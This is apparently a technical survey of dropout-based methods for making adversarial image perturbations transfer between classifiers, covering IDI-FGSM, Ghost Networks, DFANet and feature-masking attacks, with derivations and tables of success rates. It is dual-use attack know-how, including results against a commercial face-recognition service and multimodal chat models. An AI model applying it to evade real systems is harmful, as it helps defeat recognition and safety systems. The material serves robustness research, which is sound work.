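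The formula of Xie and colleagues multiplies the output of the dropout function by 1 − γ. Dropout functions in common software libraries rescale the pixels they keep, and this factor restores those pixels to their original values. Without it, products would no longer shrink, and any remaining benefit would have to come from curvature or noise.

A second-order expansion shows the role of curvature. With rescaling, the masked value of pixel i is x_i(1 + η_i), where η_i is −1 with probability γ and γ/(1 − γ) otherwise. Its mean is zero and its variance is γ/(1 − γ). Expanding the loss around the unmasked image gives

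J(x + η ⊙ x) ≈ J(x) + Σ η_i x_i g_i + ½ Σ η_i η_j x_i x_j H_ij

Here g is the gradient, H is the table of second derivatives, and the second sum runs over all pairs of pixels, including each pixel paired with itself. Averaging over the masks removes the first-order term, because each η_i has mean zero, as *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) showed for simpler models. The terms for two different pixels also vanish, because their masks are independent. What remains is

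E[J] ≈ J(x) + ½ · γ/(1 − γ) · Σ x_i² H_ii

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, derive the same expression for dropout in a network's hidden layers. (They print the denominator with the opposite sign, which would make the variance negative. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) gives the factor as 1/α − 1 for a keep probability α, which equals γ/(1 − γ).)

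When the loss curves downward along individual pixels, as it does around a smooth, sharp maximum, the entries H_ii are negative and the extra term lowers the expected loss, which favours flatter maxima. This penalty grows with the square of each pixel's value and with the dropout rate γ, whose factor rises from 0.11 at γ = 0.1 to 1 at γ = 0.5 and 9 at γ = 0.9. To second order, rescaled dropout penalises sharpness along single pixels but not interactions between pixels, because the extra term contains none of the entries H_ij for two different pixels that produce those interactions.

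However, the expansion describes real networks poorly. Most of the surrogates in these experiments use piecewise-linear units, so their logits are piecewise linear in the pixels. The cross-entropy loss is convex in the logits, so H_ii is zero or positive within each linear piece, and the extra term rewards curvature. Sharp maxima can still occur at the kinks between pieces, but the expansion cannot represent them.

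It also assumes small changes, whereas dropout sets a pixel to zero. For logistic regression, *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* found that the approximation is generally very accurate but underestimates the penalty for very confident predictions. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) disputes the approximation's general form. Under the approximation, the penalty fades as the model becomes more confident and goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. The paper's analysis suggests that the penalty does not fade with confidence and grows only linearly with γ. The disagreement matters for attacks because an iterative attack usually leaves its surrogate very confident in a wrong label.

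### Dropout and interactions: what is proved and what is measured

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, studied dropout with the same game-theoretic interactions that Wang and colleagues later measured in perturbations. They consider two units, i and j, together with s other units that form their context. The interaction between i and j is a sum of contributions from patterns, each of which needs i, j and a particular set of q context units. If r of the s context units survive dropout, the average contribution from patterns of size q changes by the factor

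[ r(r − 1) ⋯ (r − q + 1) ] / [ s(s − 1) ⋯ (s − q + 1) ]

For example, if 5 out of 10 context units survive, patterns that need one of them keep 50% of their contribution, those that need two keep 22%, and those that need three keep 8%. The proof that larger patterns lose more requires no special assumption about the network.

The further claim that dropout weakens the whole interaction assumes that most of the contributions have the same sign. For example, if patterns with one context unit contribute +5 and patterns with three contribute −4, the total is 1. Dropout changes these contributions to about +2.5 and −0.3, which raises the total to 2.2.

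The proof is about a given network with some of its units missing, while the experiments test whether networks trained with dropout end up with weaker interactions. Zhang and colleagues trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-11, on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. The interaction strengths below are in units of 10⁻⁷, and the accuracies are in per cent.

| Dropout rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
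|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, interaction | 21.73 | 15.90 | 8.77 | 8.39 | 5.24 | 3.93 |
| AlexNet, accuracy | 66.2 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 57.0 |
| VGG-11, interaction | 9.26 | 9.21 | 9.15 | 8.01 | 6.17 | 2.69 |
| VGG-11, accuracy | 61.9 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 58.1 | 28.5 |

Interactions weaken with every increase in the dropout rate, as the theory suggests, but weaker interactions do not guarantee better generalisation. AlexNet gains 1.3 points of accuracy at a rate of 0.5, while VGG-11 loses accuracy at every rate. Both networks have their weakest interactions and their worst accuracy at a rate of 0.9.

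In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 5% of the training images and trained networks until they fitted nearly all the labels. A network can fit a random label only by memorising the image. Interactions were stronger on the mislabelled images than on the correctly labelled ones in all three datasets, but the difference varied widely. Interaction strength was 0.0117 compared with 0.0065 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and 0.00289 compared with 0.00257 on Tiny ImageNet.

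None of these experiments involves adversarial transfer. Wang and colleagues partly connect dropout to transfer by describing the skip gradient method as a kind of dropout in the backward pass and citing Zhang and colleagues' proof as evidence that the method lowers interactions. That proof covers dropping units in the forward pass, so it does not directly apply to a method that changes only the gradients. Wang and colleagues' own measurements, which show lower interactions for the skip gradient method, are better evidence. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* includes an attack with dropout inside the surrogate among the twelve methods that it says reduce interactions, and it treats this reduction as the essential reason they transfer better.

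The argument for dropout on input pixels is still an inference. Masking pixels shrinks their joint effects in the expected loss, so an attack on that loss should rely less on those effects. Perturbations with weaker interactions between pixels tend to transfer better, but this correlation has exceptions. A direct test would compute perturbations of equal size with and without input dropout, then compare their interactions and transfer.

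Research on the order of interactions makes the inference more plausible. An interaction's order is the number of other image parts in its context. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial perturbations change high-order interactions much more than low-order ones. According to *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, high-order interactions transfer less well. Dropout thins out every context, so it should weaken high-order interactions most.

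### Noise, lost signal and the cost of averaging

The calculation for the two-number example used the exact average over masks. An attacker who draws one mask per step gets a much less reliable estimate of that average. The table shows what happens to b once a has reached its limit of 1. The gradient for b is +0.4 if the mask keeps both numbers, −0.6 if it keeps only b, and zero if it drops b.

| Dropout rate γ | Average gradient for b | Masks that push b up | Masks that push b down |
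|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.27 | 81% | 9% |
| 0.3 | +0.07 | 49% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 36% | 24% |
| 0.45 | −0.03 | 30% | 25% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | 9% | 21% |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | 1% | 9% |

At γ = 0.5, the average gradient is −0.05, but its standard deviation from mask to mask is 0.36, about seven times as large. Plain gradient steps would still move b downward over a long run. With the sign function, every step has the same size, so only the last two columns matter. They are equal at γ = 0.5, so b has no average drift. The dropout rate must exceed 0.5, instead of 0.4, before sign steps with one mask move b the right way on average.

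The percentages in the last two columns stay the same if dropout rescales the kept values. The average gradient for b is then +0.4 at every rate, but above γ = 0.5, sign steps with one mask still move b downward on average. So the noise and the sign function together can counter the overfitting, even though the expected loss has not changed.

The noise in this example is unusually severe because each of the two parts is either present or absent. In a real image, a network may respond to the sum of many pixels. If the sum includes 100 equal pixel values and γ is 0.5, the masked sum varies by only about 10% around its average. A single mask therefore gives a fairly accurate gradient for effects that depend on broad regions, but a poor one for effects that depend on a few pixels.

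Raising the dropout rate eventually weakens the useful signal as well. In the table, the average push in the right direction peaks at γ = 0.7 and then falls. At γ = 0.9, b does not move on nine steps out of ten because the mask drops it.

A real surrogate must also still recognise what remains of the photograph, or its gradients will have little to do with the task. Xie and colleagues tested seven networks on 1,000 unperturbed images and found that accuracy and loss hardly changed at dropout rates up to 0.5. Jin and colleagues dropped patches of 16 × 16 pixels and averaged the predictions over 64 masks. They found that dropping half of the patches largely preserved accuracy, but dropping three quarters reduced it significantly. Accuracy declined more gradually for vision transformers than for convolutional networks, probably because vision transformers' training already includes random masking.

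The flat curves up to γ = 0.5 are also a reason not to apply the (1 − γ)^k rule too literally. Recognising a dog surely depends on joint effects of many pixels, and these evidently survive the loss of half the pixels, presumably because the image repeats the same information many times. Xie and colleagues point out that dropout does weaken adversarial images and restores the correct label for some of them. If a perturbation's joint effects are less redundant than the photograph's, dropout would mostly remove the perturbation's effects. That would explain both observations, but neither is a direct test of it.

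An attacker can reduce the noise by drawing R masks per step and averaging their gradients before taking the sign. This divides the variance by R and the standard deviation by √R, so halving the noise takes four times as many gradient computations. In the two-number example at γ = 0.45, a single mask pushes b up more often than down, which is the wrong direction. Averaging over just two masks corrects this, with b going up on 36% of steps and down on 43%.

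In the poisoning attack of Aghakhani and colleagues, dropout made the loss vary so much that the attack had trouble converging. Averaging over three dropout draws per step raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points in their harder setting, where the victim retrains the whole network. In the easier setting, where the victim trains only a final linear layer, 4,000 iterations took 47 minutes with one draw, 88 minutes with three and 141 minutes with five. Going from three draws to five raised the average success rate in that setting by less than one percentage point.

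Reducing noise can hurt, at least in ordinary training. Wei and colleagues trained language models with dropout and varied the number of masks they averaged over in each update. The expected loss stayed the same, but the models did worse on new text as the number of masks increased. Performance recovered when they added the missing noise back artificially. Whether noise also helps a transfer attack is uncertain. It could keep the image from settling on a narrow maximum, but a ten-step attack has little time to recover from a bad step.

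Momentum provides some averaging over dropout masks without extra gradient computations, because each gradient in its running total comes from a different mask. After ten steps at μ = 1, the total combines gradients from ten masks, each computed at a slightly different image. Averaging over ten masks at the current image would give a different result and require ten gradient computations for a single step.

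## Randomly dropping input pixels: the method and its results

### One step of the attack

Xie and colleagues call their attack the input dropout iterative fast gradient sign method, or IDI-FGSM. It differs from I-FGSM only in the image at which the attacker computes the gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(Drop(xₜ, 1 − γ) · (1 − γ), y)) }

In each iteration, the attacker does the following:

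1. Copy the current adversarial image and set each pixel value in the copy to zero with probability γ.
2. Run the thinned copy through the surrogate and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Add α times the sign of that gradient to the full image.
4. Clip the result to the budget, discard the copy and draw a new mask for the next iteration.

The first 1 − γ in the formula is the share of pixel values that the dropout function keeps. The second 1 − γ cancels the function's rescaling. If the dropout function did not rescale, this second factor would turn a kept value of 0.50 into 0.45 at γ = 0.1. That would probably do little harm, since Lin and colleagues found that scaling a whole image hardly changes a network's loss.

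Image values range from −1 to 1, so a dropped value becomes the middle of the range, not black. Its gradient is zero, so the plain attack does not update it in that iteration. At γ = 0.1, the plain attack can update each value in about 45 of 50 iterations. With momentum, a dropped value can still change because the running total includes its earlier gradients. With translation invariance, it can change because the attack smooths gradients across neighbouring pixels before taking the sign.

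Xie and colleagues' pseudocode does not match their formula. It overwrites the adversarial image with the thinned copy, so dropped values never return. At γ = 0.1, only about 0.5% of the original values would remain after 50 iterations, and the photograph would disappear. The pseudocode also clips only to the range from −1 to 1, which would not enforce the perturbation budget. The formula, in which thinning affects only the gradient, must be the intended method.

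### Several dropout rates at once

A second version, IDEI-FGSM, makes five copies of the image at each step, with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. It averages their logits with equal weights and computes a single cross-entropy loss from the average. The copy with a dropout rate of 0 is intact, so every pixel value contributes to the gradient at every step.

Averaging the logits gives all five copies equal weight in a single loss. Averaging five separate losses would weight them unequally, because dropout restores the correct label for some adversarial images, and cross-entropy has a very small gradient when a network is confident in the correct label. A copy that had recovered its label would therefore hardly influence the step, although it shows where the perturbation is fragile. The method needs five gradient computations per step instead of one.

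### More iterations and higher dropout rates

The main test of whether dropout reduces overfitting used Inception v3 as the surrogate and the three ensemble-trained models as targets. Xie and colleagues added input dropout to DI-TI-MI-FGSM and ran the attack for up to 200 iterations. With dropout, the success rate was 15.5 percentage points higher at 200 iterations than at 10, whereas without it the rate rose and then fell.

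This comparison isolates dropout well, because both attacks had the same budget and the same choice of step sizes. Part of the 15.5 points surely comes from the perturbation filling its budget after the tenth step, but the attack without dropout also had that advantage and still declined. However, the evidence comes from only one surrogate and three related defences, and Xie and colleagues do not state which of their two step sizes, 1.6 or 16, produced the figure.

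They also varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, with 50 iterations and a step size of 1.6.

| Targets | Rates that improved transfer | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended models | up to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ensemble-trained models | up to 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Models from the feature-denoising work | not stated | 0.4 or 0.5 |

Xie and colleagues considered dropout harmless to the label because the networks still recognise unperturbed photographs at dropout rates up to 0.5. That limit doesn't predict which rate gives the best transfer, which stops improving at 0.2 on undefended models. An attacker also has to choose the rate without knowing the target's defence. Xie and colleagues chose 0.1 after seeing results on the same models they used in their main comparisons, which may favour their method slightly.

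### The reported success rates

The table gives success rates in per cent for attacks computed on Inception v3. The last two columns add input dropout to DI-TI-MI-FGSM.

| Target | No dropout | Dropout at 0.1 | Five rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 67.3 | 80.5 | 89.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.7 | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 51.9 | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 50.5 | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 50.8 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
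| IncRes-v2ens | 39.4 | 54.3 | 57.5 |

Xie and colleagues repeated this with three other surrogates. Over all 24 pairs of surrogate and target, the average was 58.3% without dropout, 73.7% with one dropout rate and 79.7% with five. Five rates did better than one in 23 of the 24 pairs.

They then computed perturbations on four undefended networks at once. These are the averages over three ensemble-trained models and over three models from the feature-denoising work:

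| Attack | Ensemble-trained (%) | Feature-denoising work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DI-TI-MI-FGSM | 78.1 | 5.4 |
| The same with dropout at 0.1 | 95.3 | 10.6 |
| The same with five rates | 96.2 | 10.3 |
| DI-TI-PI-FGSM | 87.3 | 10.9 |
| The same with dropout at 0.1 | 87.4 | 12.3 |

The main result is the 96.2%, but the same images fooled the feature-denoising group only about one time in ten. A higher dropout rate might have worked better there, since 0.4 or 0.5 did best in the sweep. The benefit of dropout also depends on the attack it is combined with, as it added almost nothing to the patch-wise attack, DI-TI-PI-FGSM, on the ensemble-trained models.

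### How much of the gain comes from longer runs

These tables compare attacks that used different amounts of computation. Xie and colleagues state that the earlier attacks ran for 10 iterations, and that all experiments after their iteration study used 50. The attacks without dropout therefore seem to have run for 10 iterations and those with dropout for 50. The five-rate version would then have used 250 gradient computations per surrogate, 25 times as many as its baseline.

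Dropout should weaken an attack on its own surrogate, but when Inception-ResNet v2 was the surrogate, the success rate on it rose from 97.0% to 99.6%. Extra iterations would also explain this rise.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran the missing baseline, DI-TI-MI-FGSM without dropout, in a follow-up with the same first author, *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples With a Noise Data Enhancement Framework*. They used 50 iterations on four undefended surrogates. The table combines the two papers' averages on the ensemble-trained models, assuming the dropout runs also lasted 50 iterations.

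| Attack on four surrogates | Iterations | Step size | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 10 | 1.6 | 78.1 |
| No dropout | 50 | 3.2 | 92.6 |
| Dropout at 0.1 | 50 | 1.6 | 95.3 |
| Five rates | 50 | 1.6 | 96.2 |

Longer runs with larger steps raised success by 14.5 points without dropout. That leaves dropout at a single rate with only 2.7 points of the 17.2-point gain suggested by the original table. The estimate is rough because the step sizes differ and the numbers come from separate papers. But both papers used the same budget and 1,000 images from the same competition, and their figures for plain I-FGSM from Inception v3 agree to within two points.

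The remaining 2.7-point difference is more useful to an attacker than it may seem, because the success rate is already close to 100%. The failure rate falls from 7.4% to 4.7% with one dropout rate and to 3.8%, about half the original, with five.

With a single surrogate, dropout probably accounts for more of the gain. On undefended targets, attacks from Inception v3 gained 14.3 points in the table. Xie and colleagues found that going from 10 to 50 iterations without dropout added 6.9 points on average, which leaves roughly half of the gain for dropout. On the ensemble-trained targets, the gain was 17.5 points, but there is no stated figure for 50 iterations without dropout. The sweep over dropout rates at least confirms that dropout helps, because it started at a rate of zero and used 50 iterations throughout.

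### An independent test with equal iterations

In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the five-rate version as a baseline for their own attack. They added it to MI-FGSM and gave every attack ten iterations and a perturbation budget of 16. The table shows average success over ten undefended models, including the surrogate.

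| Surrogate | MI-FGSM (%) | With five-rate dropout (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 56.5 | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 3.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 57.8 | 64.7 | 6.9 |
| Inception v3 | 40.5 | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| Inception v4 | 43.7 | 46.5 | 2.8 |
| ViT | 53.6 | 66.8 | 13.2 |
| PiT | 52.1 | 68.2 | 16.1 |
| Visformer | 57.8 | 76.2 | 18.4 |
| Swin | 41.6 | 62.2 | 20.6 |

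The average gain is 2.8 points on the six convolutional networks and 17.1 points on the four transformers. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, five-rate dropout raised success from 49.3% to 56.7%, a gain of 7.4 points, compared with 22 points for the same pair in the original table. Unequal run lengths obviously explain part of the gap, though the attacks also differ because Zhu and colleagues left out DI and TI.

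It is unclear why dropout helps so much more on transformers. Jin and colleagues found that transformers handle missing parts of an image better. Transformer gradients may therefore remain more informative on copies with dropped pixels, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The five-rate version also computes five gradients per step, while MI-FGSM computes one, so it still uses more computation for the same number of iterations.

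Dropout weakened the attack on most of the surrogates themselves, as expected when the runs have equal length. On Inception v4, for example, white-box success fell from 97.1% to 92.5%.

Ten iterations may also be too few to show the full benefit. Zhu and colleagues ran 13 attacks for up to 100 iterations with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Success with five-rate dropout rose from 53.7% at 10 iterations to 59.2% at 50 and 60.8% at 100, the largest late gain among the 13. A related attack that masks whole blocks of the image fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. They did not run plain MI-FGSM beyond 10 iterations, but Qin and colleagues had found that its success hardly changes between 10 and 400. If that also holds here, dropout would go from slightly behind MI-FGSM at 10 iterations to about six points ahead at 100.

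For the defended models, Zhu and colleagues computed perturbations on two convolutional networks and two transformers together.

| Defence | Five-rate dropout (%) | Block masks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 40.9 | 32.6 |
| Randomised smoothing | 38.0 | 21.1 |
| NRP | 68.0 | 49.6 |
| HGD | 73.1 | 72.9 |

Dropping single pixels did at least as well as masking blocks against all four defences, and much better against three. This may be because scattered missing pixels resemble fine noise, so a perturbation that still works when they are missing is more likely to work under the noise in randomised smoothing. But block masks did better on GPT-4V and Bard, two commercial models of the time, by 14.9 and 11.2 points respectively. The defence results don't include a plain MI-FGSM baseline, so they show which kind of mask did better but not how much either improves on MI-FGSM alone.

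Zhu and colleagues' own attack chooses combinations from ten kinds of transformation, including dropout. When they removed one kind at a time, average success fell from 89.7% to 82.4% without dropout and to 76.8% without block masks. Every removal lowered success by at least 3.1 points, so part of each loss may come from having fewer transformations to choose from. Still, the other nine kinds evidently do not fully replace dropout.

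### Erasing only the perturbation

REI-FGSM, a follow-up attack by Xie, Shi and colleagues, sets random rectangles of the perturbation to zero. Unlike input dropout, it leaves the photograph intact. It uses the loss at x + T(δ), where T is the random erasing, instead of the loss at T(x + δ). This is closer to the interaction measure than input dropout is.

This attack, which erases only the perturbation, tolerates far more erasing than one that also erases the photograph. With a single rectangle and Inception v3 as the surrogate, transfer was best when the rectangle covered 50% of the image for undefended targets and 80% for ensemble-trained ones. When the rectangle also removed the photograph, transfer began to fall once it covered more than 5% of the image, and fell sharply above 40%. Damage to the photograph may therefore be one reason why the best pixel dropout rate is so low, although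 the networks' accuracy on photographs with dropped pixels gives little sign of this.

Several small rectangles worked better than one large one. Xie, Shi and colleagues ran 50-iteration attacks with different numbers of rectangles, each covering 10% of the image. The success rate on Inception v4 was 51.8% with one rectangle, 69.2% with eight and 64.5% with twenty.

Their main comparison between REI-FGSM and I-FGSM appears to use ten iterations for both, which avoids the problem in the earlier paper. Erasing raised success by 17.3 points on average over 24 pairs of surrogate and target. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and eight rectangles, the figures also show what a longer run adds:

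| Target | I-FGSM, 10 iterations | REI-FGSM, 10 iterations | REI-FGSM, 50 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 29.6 | 56.5 | 69.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.3 | 48.8 | 65.4 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 11.7 | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 5.5 | 11.3 | 10.8 |

The extra 40 iterations help a great deal on the undefended models but not on the ensemble-trained ones. On the ensemble-trained models, erasing parts of the perturbation prevents a large decline but does not produce the continued rise that Xie and colleagues reported for pixel dropout. However, their attack also included momentum, DI and TI.

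In a single experiment with those three components added and four surrogates, the attack ran for 50 iterations both with and without erasing. Its average success rate on the ensemble-trained models was 92.6% without erasing and 97.0% with it. This 4.4-point gain is similar to the 2.7 to 3.6 points estimated above for pixel dropout.

### Later attacks that mask the image

*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021), or FIA, also drops random pixels, but does so to find out which of the surrogate's internal features matter. It averages the gradient of the true label's logit with respect to an intermediate layer over many copies of the image, each with different pixels dropped. Gradients specific to one model should vary between copies and cancel in the average, while those tied to the object should remain. The attack then suppresses the features with the largest average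 gradients.

*Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (2022) recomputes these weights during the attack and adds momentum to them. It tested drop probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that a high probability in the first iteration and a low one in later iterations worked well. The random patch attack (RPA), from *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* (2022), estimates the weights with masks made of patches of various sizes instead of single pixels.

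The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues has no results for pixel dropout, but it tests several of these related methods for ten iterations with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The averages below cover its seven undefended targets and five defences. The learned patch mask (LPM) searches for image regions that the surrogate relies on too specifically and drops them. MaskBlock masks one block of the image at a time and accumulates the gradients.

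| Attack | Undefended targets (%) | Defences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| LPM | 36.7 | 32.1 |
| MaskBlock | 39.9 | 32.8 |
| FIA | 39.4 | 31.8 |
| RPA | 65.3 | 46.2 |

*MaskBlock* (Fan and colleagues, 2022) reported improvements of up to about 20%. In the benchmark, MaskBlock's largest gain over MI-FGSM on any one target was 8.8 points, and its average gain on the defences was little more than one point. Masking blocks of the image therefore gives a modest improvement at ten iterations with a convolutional surrogate, much like pixel dropout in Zhu and colleagues' test.

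RPA does far better than FIA, although both use masks to weight internal features. This is likely because RPA's masks are larger and more varied. Patches can hide whole parts of an object, while scattered missing pixels leave its outline visible. But the benchmark did not vary the masks alone, so other implementation differences could account for some of the gap.

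## Dropout inside the network and in the backward pass

Pixel dropout changes only the surrogate's input. An attacker who has the surrogate's weights can also drop features between its layers or disturb the connections between those layers. Alternatively, the attacker can leave the forward pass intact and change only the gradients as they propagate back to the image.

### What changes in the chain rule

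Starting from the image h₀, each layer of a network computes features from the previous layer's output, h_{l+1} = f_l(h_l). Backpropagation starts with the gradient at the output and multiplies it by each layer's derivatives in turn, until it reaches the image.

If a mask m drops some of the features, the layer computes f_l(m ⊙ h_l). The gradient entries for the dropped features become zero, and every later layer works on different features, so its derivatives change too. The result is the true gradient of the thinned network's loss. Changing only the backward pass leaves all the features as they were but replaces some of the derivatives, so it usually doesn't produce the gradient of any loss.

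Many networks consist of residual blocks, which add their input to the output of a small subnetwork F:

h_{l+1} = h_l + F(h_l)

The input reaches the sum through a skip connection, which contributes the 1 in the block's derivative, 1 + F′. In the table, λ is a random number close to 1 and ρ is a fixed number below 1.

| Method | What it changes | Random? | Effect on the derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
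| Ghost Networks (dropout version), DFANet | Hidden features | Yes | Taken at the thinned features, zero for dropped ones |
| Ghost Networks (scaling version) | Skip connections | Yes | λ + F′ instead of 1 + F′ |
| PatchOut | Patches of the perturbation | Yes | Zero at the image for masked patches |
| Skip gradient method | Backward pass only | No | 1 + ρF′ instead of 1 + F′ |
| Linear backpropagation | Backward pass only | No | Activation functions count as linear |
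| Pay No Attention | Backward pass only | No | Attention weights count as constants |
| Token Gradient Regularization | Backward pass only | No | Zero for extreme tokens, smaller for the rest |

### Ghost Networks

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2018) turns one trained network into many by disturbing its internal features. Each disturbed version, called a "ghost", needs no training or storage of its own because a fresh set of random numbers defines it.

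For networks without skip connections, such as Inception v3, they put dropout throughout the network:

h_{l+1} = f_l( m_l ⊙ h_l / (1 − Λ) )

Here Λ is the dropout rate. In preliminary tests by Li and colleagues, switching on only the dropout layers a network was trained with did not help transfer. Dense dropout requires very low rates because the losses compound from layer to layer. A signal passing through 50 masked layers survives 74% of the time at Λ = 0.006, but only 0.5% at Λ = 0.1. Li and colleagues chose rates that lowered a network's accuracy by about 10%, which gave 0.006 for Inception v3 and 0.012 for Inception v4.

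For residual networks, they multiplied each skip connection by its own random factor λ, drawn uniformly between 1 − Λ and 1 + Λ. The factors compound as they do in dropout, although nothing is dropped. On ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks, Λ was 0.22. The part of the gradient that travels only along skip connections is multiplied by all 16 factors, whose product has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.54.

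Both versions keep the average size of each signal unchanged and use tiny dropout rates, so neither can do much to shrink joint effects the way pixel dropout without rescaling does. Any benefit must come mainly from the variety of the ghost networks.

The attack uses a new ghost at each iteration, so ten iterations use ten ghosts with the same amount of computation as an ordinary attack. Li and colleagues compared this with other arrangements, using a perturbation budget of 8, ten steps and 5,000 images that all nine of their models classified correctly. The table shows MI-FGSM's average success rate, in per cent, on the eight models other than the surrogate, three of which were ensemble-trained.

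| Attacked at each step | Relative cost | From ResNet-50 | From Inception v3 | Average of six surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | 1 | 29.4 | 13.7 | 23.7 |
| The same ghost every time | 1 | 17.4 | 5.6 | 13.9 |
| One new ghost | 1 | 39.4 | 17.6 | 30.7 |
| The same ten ghosts every time | 10 | 44.5 | 17.9 | 33.9 |
| Ten new ghosts | 10 | 50.6 | 28.3 | 44.3 |

A single fixed ghost is a much worse surrogate than the original network, but changing the ghost at every step makes the attack better than using the original. The disturbance itself therefore hurts the attack, and the gain comes from the variation between steps. Part of the gain in the last row's average comes from ResNet-152, where success rose to 64.9%, but the other five surrogates also improved. The two rows that need the most computation lack a comparison in which the original network gets ten gradient computations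 per step, for example on noisy copies of the image, so it's unclear how much of their improvement requires ghosts.

The gain was smaller against defended models. When Li and colleagues attacked six undefended networks together, adding ghosts raised MI-FGSM's average success on the three ensemble-trained models from 24.3% to 31.2%. When they added ghosts to the winning attack from a 2017 NeurIPS competition, its success against the top three defences rose from 33.6% to 39.6%.

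#### The 2026 benchmark figure

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Ghost Networks averages 43.9%, compared with 66.8% for a plain attack on four networks at once. They report that every attack in this comparison used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 together as surrogates. They attribute the weak results of methods like Ghost Networks largely to limited diversity among the ghosts.

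The figures for Ghost Networks don't fit that description. The plain attack fooled each of the four surrogates at least 99.4% of the time. Ghost Networks fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time, but VGG-16 only 77.4%, MobileNet-v2 70.6% and Inception v3 51.6%. The last three rates are typical of transfer to unseen models, so its perturbations almost certainly came from ResNet-50 alone. It should therefore be compared with MI-FGSM from ResNet-50, which averaged 38.3%. Ghost Networks did better than that attack on 11 of the 12 other models.

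The exception is the transformer Swin, where Ghost Networks scored 9.9% and MI-FGSM scored 28.1%. The 9.9% may be a misprint, since attacks that scored about the same as Ghost Networks on the other transformers scored around 40% on Swin.

Limited diversity could still be a weakness, but the comparison does not test it. Li and colleagues had measured diversity among ghosts of one ResNet-50 by comparing their output probabilities. The ghosts differed at least about as much as three separately trained ResNet-50s did. An attack on three new ghosts of one ResNet-50 per step also beat an attack on the three trained networks, by an average of 52.5% to 46.8% with momentum and the same amount of computation. Both averages include the surrogate's own architecture among the targets. However, models with different outputs can still have the same weaknesses, and all the ghosts share one set of weights.

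### DFANet: dropout in face recognition

A face-recognition network converts each photograph into a list of features and classifies two photographs as the same person if their features are close enough. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) altered photographs of one person to move their features towards another person's. Their method, DFANet, applies dropout to the output of every convolutional layer. It draws new masks at each step and uses them in both the forward and backward passes.

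The table shows average attack success rates, in per cent, over 12 pairs of surrogate and target models. All the models were ResNet-50s, each trained on a different face dataset. The budget was 10.

| Attack | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 27.8 | 63.5 |
| With momentum | 39.1 | 85.2 |
| With momentum and diverse inputs | 78.7 | 88.3 |

These gains are much larger than those for pixel dropout on ImageNet, but dropout adds much less when the attack also uses diverse inputs. The runs also differed in length. The attacks with dropout ran for 1,500 iterations, whereas the figures for the plain iterative attack are identical to those from an earlier test with about 13 iterations.

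In a separate experiment, Zhong and Deng ran attacks from one ResNet-50 for between 13 and 1,500 iterations. Without dropout or diverse inputs, success hardly changed with more iterations, so longer runs would not have helped the first two baselines much. With momentum and diverse inputs, success kept rising. Adding dropout to this attack made it weaker at first, but it improved faster and eventually overtook the version without dropout. Each step uses different masks, so a short run covers too few of them to make up for the weaker gradients.

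Zhong and Deng also tracked the distance between the two faces' features, which the attack minimises, on the surrogate and on three targets. This is more direct evidence about overfitting than success rates. Without dropout, the distance fell steadily on the surrogate but much less on the targets. With dropout, the distance on the surrogate fluctuated and ended higher, but the distances on the targets ended lower. When the attack combined dropout, momentum and diverse inputs, the distances on the surrogate and targets were almost equal. Dropout therefore made the attack fit the surrogate less closely and work better on the targets, as the overfitting account predicts. The experiment used 100 pairs of faces, and the three targets had the same architecture as the surrogate.

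The best dropout rate was about 0.1 for ResNet-50, 0.05 for Inception-ResNet and 0.025 for MobileNet. Attacks succeeded less often above these rates. A residual network may tolerate more dropout because its skip connections carry the signal past the masked layers.

Zhong and Deng attacked Face++, a commercial service, by combining three surrogates with momentum and diverse inputs. Dropout added 1.8 to 5.4 percentage points to the attack's success rate, depending on the surrogates and on how strictly the service matched faces.

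### One mask or several per step

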